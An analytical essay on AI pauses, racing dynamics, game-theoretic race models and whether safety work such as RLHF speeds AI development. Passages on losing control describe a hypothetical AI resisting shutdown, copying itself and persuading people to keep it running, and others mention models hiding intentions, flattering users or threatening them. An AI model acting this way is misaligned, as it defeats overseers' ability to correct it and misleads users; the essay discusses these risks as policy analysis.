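Not all past restrictions lasted. The American government once limited exports of encryption software, sought a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that terrorism with dynamite led to expanded surveillance that Americans came to accept. AI is more like encryption in that many businesses would have a strong interest in removing the restrictions.

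If countries agreed to halt AI development, someone would have to decide when it was safe to continue. An international body with this power might need access to each country's secret algorithms, and Carlsmith worries that such arrangements would concentrate power over AI. Without such a body, it may be unclear who can end the pause.

### Would a pause ever end?

Belrose warned in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that enforcing a ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny" and referred readers to Matthew Barnett for the argument. Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions, not necessarily permanent, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date.

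Barnett thought governments would extend a temporary pause by default. If companies had to prove a new system was safe, they might fail for decades, because the main fear is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. People would also become more reluctant to end the pause the longer it lasted, because they would fear a compute overhang.

A long pause would also get harder to enforce over time. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years, so a ban that made chips ten times more expensive would lose its effect within about seven to ten years. Better algorithms would reduce the cost of training further. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, since any country that left the agreement could become immensely rich.

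These claims are in tension. If enforcement becomes that difficult, most long pauses will collapse. A pause can be permanent only if governments accept extreme surveillance to maintain it, and many would surely prefer to resume development. Barnett recognised that enforcement could be seen as either infeasible or extremely burdensome, and counted both as reasons not to seek an indefinite pause, but only the second is a reason to expect permanent tyranny.

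Earlier moratoria ended in very different ways.

| Restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, and testing continued underground. |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in 1975, and the work resumed. |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | A three-month moratorium led to a full phase-out. The last reactors closed in 2023. |
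| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | The government resumed funding in 2017 with a new review process. It ordered another halt in 2025. |
| Human cloning, from the 1990s | Many countries still ban it. |

Recombinant DNA work combines genetic material from different organisms, and the gain-of-function research in question makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists in both fields wanted to continue and could say what precautions would make the work acceptable. Few people want to clone a human being, and many have moral objections that safety tests could not resolve. The nuclear powers could give up atmospheric tests because underground tests served most of the same purposes.

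Germany's moratorium is the best support for Barnett's argument, but its history was unusual. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and its government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the Fukushima accident in Japan. The moratorium gave a large, established anti-nuclear movement the chance to restore the earlier policy.

Demand for AI is enormous, as it was in the cases where restrictions ended, which makes a permanent ban less likely. But as with the restrictions that lasted, nobody has an agreed test that would show when it was safe to continue. A pause is therefore more likely to end if the law sets conditions that developers can realistically meet. A law that requires proof of safety without saying what would count as proof could accidentally become a permanent ban.

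Germany's nuclear phase-out also shows that giving up a useful technology can do harm. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha studied the closure of about half the country's nuclear capacity after 2011. They used a machine-learning model trained on hourly power plant data to estimate how plants would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The 2019 version put the cost at about $12 billion a year, including about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. The final version gives a lower estimate, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of the cost still comes from deaths, and it exceeds the expected benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents unless one greatly overestimates the danger of accidents.

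The estimate depends on a reconstruction of what would have happened without the closures. It fell between versions, which shows how uncertain such a reconstruction is, even with hourly data. It also concerns one country that could buy electricity from its neighbours. A permanent ban on advanced AI would do far more harm than the closures if AI could cure most diseases, but nobody can measure benefits that have not yet arrived. The German case is more useful as a warning that people can overlook the harm an intervention does, since voters remember Fukushima but hardly anyone can name a person who died because a German reactor closed.

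### Would anyone restart AI?

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely. Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also sees no reason to assume that the present generation will make this decision better than a later one.

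But people may keep delaying even if they never forget. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. A society could treat the launch of superintelligence the same way, because the danger is immediate and most of the benefits come later. This can happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of leaders may prefer to wait a few decades.

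Competition normally prevents such endless delay. Bostrom considers a pause that a leading company adopts alone the least likely kind to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which the company resumes training if others do not follow its example. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a popular movement against AI instead of officials' technical judgment. Bostrom considers a strictly enforced worldwide ban the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

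In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would frighten away investors, who would be hard to bring back. On this view, cheaper computing and growing investment drive AI progress, so without those investors it would depend on cheaper computing alone.

This is a good argument that a pause could last much longer than planned, but a weak argument that it would last forever. If the price of computing keeps halving every two to three years, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost $1 billion in seven to ten years and $100 million in thirteen to twenty, even with no progress on algorithms. Far more companies and governments could afford it by then. Investors' caution alone would not stop them all from trying, so a permanent pause would need a continually enforced ban.

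Even a small chance of permanence could matter if a future without superintelligence would be very bad. Let *q* be the probability that a pause never ends, and suppose that a pause that does end lowers the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 15%. Count a safe arrival of superintelligence as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a permanent ban as *v*. Doing nothing is then worth 0.75, and pausing is worth

0.85(1 − *q*) + *vq*.

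If a permanent ban is as bad as a catastrophe (*v* = 0), pausing is better only if the chance of the pause becoming permanent (*q*) is below about 12%. If a permanent ban is half as good as a safe arrival (*v* = 0.5), *q* can be as high as 29%. If *v* is above 0.75, pausing is better even if the pause is certain to become permanent.

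## How could speeding up AI do harm?

Governments and companies also try to speed up AI development, which can backfire just as a pause can. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite both as signs that American policy is turning towards a race.

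### The case for going faster

The most common reason for speeding up is to keep a lead over China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Aschenbrenner gave a subtler version in June 2024, before publishing the growth model with Trammell. He argued that speeding up now would give the United States a "healthy lead", and that it could "cash in" part of that lead by slowing down at the most dangerous stage to work on alignment.

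A second reason to speed up AI is to avoid a compute overhang, so that each new level of AI society meets is only slightly stronger than the last. But companies speed AI up largely by buying more chips and letting AI do more of the research, which can itself produce a jump in capability. Gan's model has such a jump near the end even without a pause.

Acceleration also brings the benefits of AI sooner, including cures that would otherwise come too late for some people. It may help safety research too, by giving researchers stronger models to study and eventually AI systems that can do some of the research. OpenAI once based its alignment plan on building an automated researcher of roughly human ability.

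James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, please!, adds that nobody can foresee every danger, so a society should build the wealth and skill to deal with whatever happens. "Rich, technologically advanced nations have options", he writes. He also applies the growth model's argument about time spent in danger to AI. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, a world that completes them in five years is exposed to the risks for less time than one that takes twenty years.

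### Less time to make each model safe

Pethokoukis's example leaves out what developers do between steps. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a year (an invented figure). Finishing fifteen years sooner removes 0.15 from the cumulative hazard, or 0.015 for each of the ten steps. But developers have six months to prepare for each step instead of two years. If having less time raises the hazard of each step by more than 0.015, the faster route is more dangerous.

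Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a simple reason to expect such an increase. If AI develops twice as fast, each model is the best available for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it. Safety researchers then have half as much time to study it and to use it as an assistant. Stronger models do make better research tools, but a faster pace gives researchers less time with each one.

The argument assumes that monthly safety effort stays the same. A company that doubled its speed by doubling its whole budget, including safety, might do as much safety research at each level of AI capability as before. Competition makes that less likely, because a company could use the resources it spends on safety to stay ahead instead. OpenAI promised its team for aligning superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without keeping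 the promise.

Speeding up AI also makes it less useful to find out that a model is dangerous. Carlsmith distinguishes between progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", which is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of tests for deception, hidden goals or dangerous skills. A company gains little from running these tests if it will release its model whatever they find.

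Faster AI also does little to speed up protections that depend on politics, such as laws and treaties. Better alignment would not by itself stop a dictator from misusing an obedient AI or the loser of an AI race from starting a war.

### Why competing teams cut corners

A developer might see all this and still take fewer precautions than it would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a model in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

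A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* both equal 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Both teams start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. The cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so each team has a reason to cut. Both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of 0.5, where the probability of disaster is 50%.

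With five teams, each would have won anyway in only a fifth of cases, so its own recklessness costs it less. The teams now cut their safety to 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, this probability is

1 − μ/(*en*)

as long as μ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise.

The table gives the probability of disaster with μ = 1 for different amounts of information, calculated from the paper's formulas.

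| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every column when capabilities are unknown. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions when a rival is just behind, and more as its lead grows.

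Adding teams can lower the risk. In a race where skill matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is usually so capable that it doesn't need to take risks.

The model gives accelerationists some support, because a larger lead makes the leader more careful. A government could widen the gap by making the best team more capable, but it would narrow the gap by subsidising a close second. In this model, publishing estimates of how many months Chinese AI models trail American ones would also raise the danger if the gap turned out to be small. Yet countries need such information to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

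### An experiment with paid players

The teams in that model calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how real people behave in a similar contest. It analyses the choices of 338 people, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against one other.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

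A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The last two columns of the table show each player's expected earnings, in units, from a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
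|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the 10% group, a pair lost nothing by choosing Unsafe. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would have lost almost everything, but participants still chose it more than half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing how the first participants played, the researchers added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

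The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the other player's previous move. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it, but this may reflect some pairs being more reckless throughout. The analysis the researchers had planned in advance allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third, which could be due to chance.

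The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what each participant did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis, which assumes that race position has the same effect in every situation, also links being ahead with choosing Unsafe. The experiment suggests that falling behind may encourage risk-taking in some situations, but it does not establish that falling behind drives unsafe development.

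The experiment also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because nobody played without a rival. Unlike people playing for a few pounds, companies and governments have boards, voters, regulators and months to think, and they deal with several rivals at once. Most importantly, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. A real developer therefore bears only a small part of the harm it might cause and may have even less reason to be careful.

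### Provoking a rival

If people do tend to match a rival's recklessness, a country that starts racing may cause the race it fears. This is central to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that racing is against a country's own interest, even if the country would probably win. They define racing as letting one's decisions about AI be driven by the goal of reaching AGI first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the strategic situation as advocates of racing see it, and then revise it. They intend the numbers in the table mainly as a ranking of how good each outcome is for a country.

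| The country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the revisions | 3 | 1 |

They lower the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1 because a race could cause catastrophes. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Such an advantage might require a lead of many levels of capability rather than one, and a rival could prevent that lead by stealing the model, sabotaging the project or bombing its data centres. If AI began improving itself fast enough to create a huge lead anyway, the winner would be more likely to lose control of it, and then no country would hold the advantage.

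Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but if the rival's choice is fixed, racing in their revised numbers is still as good as holding back when the rival holds back, and better when the rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on the claim that a country's choice influences its rival's.

Let *a* be the probability that the rival races if the country races, and *b* the probability that it races if the country holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2*a* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*b*, so holding back is better if *b* is less than two thirds of *a*. If racing would make the rival certain to race, holding back is better if it lowers that probability below 67%. If the rival has a 90% chance of racing either way, racing is better because it is worth 1.2, while holding back is worth 0.3.

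Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real AI race had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries and many companies published their best models. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people connected with the United States. This supports the idea that the United States could provoke China into racing by racing itself, though it is hard to know what Beijing is doing in secret.

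It is less clear that restraint would reassure China. *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares Amodei's call for a slowdown to the Hongmen Banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host planned to kill his guest. It warns that shared limits, tests and monitoring could turn American industry standards into international rules that stop China from catching up. If Chinese officials share this view, an American slowdown combined with chip controls might lower *b* very little.

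Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. They note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a race between both countries could deserve a value below 0, which would make holding back better even when the rival races. Lifland would pause at once and try to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

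### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

The 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues groups the dangers of a race into three: the country that starts it may lose, the race may lead to war, or humanity may lose control of the AI that wins. Accelerationists who fear a Chinese victory have a strong reason to care about the danger of losing, because a race that America provoked could end with China ahead.

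AI could make war more likely. It might help one country find another's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, making the second country fear losing them in a first strike. Governments might let AI make more military decisions, leaving people less time to correct an error. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. A country that thought AI was about to give its rival permanent dominance might attack first.

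Rendall and colleagues are cautious about whether a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another to stop research that appears harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack becomes more plausible if one side's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed, which a successful policy of acceleration would bring about. Even then, a slower route to the same AI might alarm a rival just as much, so it is unclear how much danger acceleration adds.

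An AI race differs from earlier arms races because developers could lose control of what they build. A government can keep a new missile in storage, but a superintelligent AI with its own goals might resist being switched off, copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. A developer who discovered those goals a month after deployment might have no way to undo the mistake. Haste makes such a mistake more likely because it encourages developers to deploy systems before checking them for faults. Secrecy adds to the risk, because companies and countries that hide their methods from competitors also hide them from outside researchers who might notice a fault.

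Rendall and colleagues also reply to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use it to improve safety. They argue that a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to give it up, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They doubt that China would do nothing as the United States approached superintelligence, and they warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. The plan also leaves the slowdown until a late stage, when Gan's results suggest that pausing with dangerous models may add more risk than research removes.

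### The opponents of slowing in 2026

Amodei's September call to slow down split the AI industry from some of its usual allies. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between the major companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing to speed up.

The most powerful opponent was President Trump, who wrote, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". A month before Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Hey Dario* (2026), published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called Amodei "the most annoying CEO in the country". Kumar (2026) also argued the opposition's side in a *Time* opinion piece, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*.

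Some critics suspect the companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. The commentary in 虎嗅网 suggests that OpenAI needs relief from the cost of its data centres, that Musk wants time to catch up and that Anthropic hopes to make its own safety methods the industry standard. It adds that investors fear the leading companies will use safety requirements to keep out newcomers. These motives are plausible and give regulators good reason to distrust rules that the leading companies write. But a slowdown that benefits a company commercially can still make the world safer, and chipmakers and AI companies can also profit from speeding up AI in ways that increase the danger.

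Amodei accepts part of the accelerationists' case. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great. He proposes "pacing", which *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines as choosing how fast AI develops. Developers would go faster when security and society's defences were strong enough and slower when they were not. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, and finds pacing more promising, but complains that nobody has worked out what it would mean in practice.

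Some accelerationists may prefer a slower pace. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if rushing causes accidents. If a rushed release saved three months but had a 20% chance of causing a disaster that led governments to halt AI for two years, the average net effect would be a delay of 1.8 months. Someone who only wanted advanced AI as early as possible should then oppose the rushed release.

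## Can work meant to make AI safer make it more dangerous?

Many people would rather change the direction of AI development than its pace. They often appeal to a principle that Bostrom proposed in 2002, now known as differential technological development. The principle is to speed up technologies that protect people relative to those that endanger them. The order of inventions can matter as much as how quickly they arrive, because a vaccine is worth more if it arrives before the virus.

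To follow this principle, people need to know which technologies protect people and which endanger them, but AI research often does both. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns that safety and general capabilities are often "hard to disentangle" (quoted in Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, *AI Safety*, 2024).

Suppose safety research and capability research are easy to separate. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines where a company should find extra computing power for safety. If the computing power comes from customers, stronger models still arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for the finished AI. In the main scenario, a rule that reduces the value customers receive over the 18 months by 11.5%, and concentrates the extra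 safety work early, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Rules that also slow capability research lower the risk by at most one more percentage point for the same loss to customers.

These figures apply to safety work that leaves capabilities alone. Now suppose a project removes a fraction *a* of the cumulative hazard still to come, but also speeds AI up, which multiplies the remaining hazard by 1 + *b*. The project backfires only if

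(1 − *a*)(1 + *b*) > 1.

If a safety project removes 20% of the hazard but also speeds up AI capabilities, the speedup must increase the remaining hazard by more than 25% before the project does net harm. Showing that a safety method also helps capabilities is therefore only part of the argument against it.

### The training method behind ChatGPT

The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into chatbots. A model that has only learned to predict internet text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. To correct this, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer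 B is

1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because an answer can also score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He knew it could not solve the hardest problems, since people cannot always tell whether an answer is good and an AI might learn to deceive them. He wanted to get a basic method working first, then build better ones on it.

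OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The following January, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was at OpenAI, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argued that companies would have developed something similar once it became profitable, and that without this work, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then rushed to catch up.

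Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

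Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka put the delay at about eight to sixteen weeks. If RLHF was responsible for half of Habryka's figure, it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks.

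In Gan's main scenario, each month of safety research removes about 8.3% of the later hazard. At that rate, RLHF would have to remove about 15% of the later hazard to make up for eight lost weeks, but only about 1% to make up for a few lost days. These figures probably overstate the loss, because researchers could learn less in a week from the weaker models of the time.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF could not have done any good, because it made no difference if others would have invented RLHF anyway and accelerated AI if they would not have. But as Christiano pointed out, inventing a safety method earlier gives researchers more time to build on it. Any acceleration also has to be weighed against the benefits.

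Later evidence was mixed. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened users. Habryka cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could determine whether people would pay for a product. Another commenter blamed poor training data. A few months later, researchers at Meta and several universities trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 well-chosen examples, without RLHF. People judged its answers at least as good as those of an RLHF-trained OpenAI model 65% of the time. This supports Christiano, although testing a chatbot on ordinary questions reveals little about how it behaves when users try to provoke it.

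RLHF can also hide problems, because it rewards answers that people like. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made its chatbot flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Christiano has responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that researchers can still train models without RLHF for comparison, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading people.

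Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defends RLHF as real safety research because later methods depended on it. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. RLHF probably brought advanced AI forward by between a few days and a couple of months. Whether it did net harm depends on how much it and its successors reduced the danger, which nobody has measured.

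### Do companies respond to safety by going faster?

A safety method can speed up AI development even if it doesn't make AI more capable, because it can reduce the danger that waiting would remove and so give companies less reason to wait. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the size of this effect in a model of three competing companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys all three.

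An AI company in a race accepts a one-month delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the companies decided together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from each company's fear of losing the prize, and the rest arises because each company bears only a third of the danger it adds.

Suppose a rule makes every company use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The companies respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%.

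Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if capability research stays at 50% | Capability research the companies choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Faster racing between companies cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain, so most of the gain remains. The work would make AI more dangerous only if racing cancelled more than 100% of the gain.

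A similar dispute arose over car safety. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives it saved. A 2003 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws saved lives and found no significant sign of more dangerous driving.

The model may exaggerate the offset because its companies earn no revenue from customers along the way, so they have none to lose by abandoning them. Safer AI also doesn't always make companies speed up. They also raise capability research to 95% if safety research is only three quarters as productive as assumed, because waiting then achieves too little to be worthwhile.

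In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. By Gan's figures, audits that pushed every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would help, but far less than combining the same spending with a common limit on capability research, which would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

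Safety work is more likely to backfire when it fixes the flaw that was delaying a product's release. Wei Dai, a writer excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes problems that company leaders can easily see from problems they are likely to miss. Leaders will probably not release an AI with an obvious problem, so solving that problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to find the less obvious ones.

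Suppose, with invented figures, that an obvious flaw will delay a release for 24 months, and that researchers have a 60% chance of solving a hidden, more dangerous problem by then. If somebody fixes the obvious flaw after 12 months and the company releases the AI at once, the chance that researchers have solved the hidden problem is only 30%. The fix has raised the chance of a dangerous release from 40% to 70%. But it raises the risk only if the company would otherwise have waited. If the company would have released the AI with the obvious flaw, fixing it takes no time away from work on the hidden problem. Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot suggests that companies do not always wait.

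### When worried people start AI companies

Concern about safety has also created new competitors. In a May 2015 email that became public years later in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December, they and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". ArcaMax reports that Musk gave it tens of millions of dollars on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit.

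In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race that left too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with any careful project with good values that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A year later, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

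In 2023, Anthropic also argued that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. To avoid speeding up the field, the company had used its first Claude model, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public once rival products had nearly caught up.

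Anthropic later became a leading competitor. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that they would not push capabilities forward, then pushed them forward without clearly acknowledging the change. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing as making recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, the core of its business plan. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, though a month later it announced its six-week delay.

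*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement and that the signatories included AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, had led early work at OpenAI on RLHF for language models. Constantin quotes Hendrycks as saying that the signatories all feared a company that equated its own power with the good of humanity, but agreed on little else.

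The accusation of inconsistency is serious, but it does not show that Anthropic has made the world more dangerous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Whichever company is ahead could be the most likely to do so, even if its presence has lowered the total risk.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should be among those building it. It calls this a "calculated bet" in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a Hacker News commenter. Some competitors have also copied its precautions, as Amodei hoped. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed with a similar framework within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. But competitors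 could also follow Anthropic in weakening their precautions. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026 by dropping its promises to pause unilaterally.

Gan's model can be used to roughly compare the harm of an extra competitor with the benefit of the good example it might set. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies racing. Adding a third company just like them raises it to 75%, solely because stronger competition makes everyone go faster. To bring the risk back down to about 54%, the newcomer would have to persuade all three companies to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, five times the industry's previous effort.

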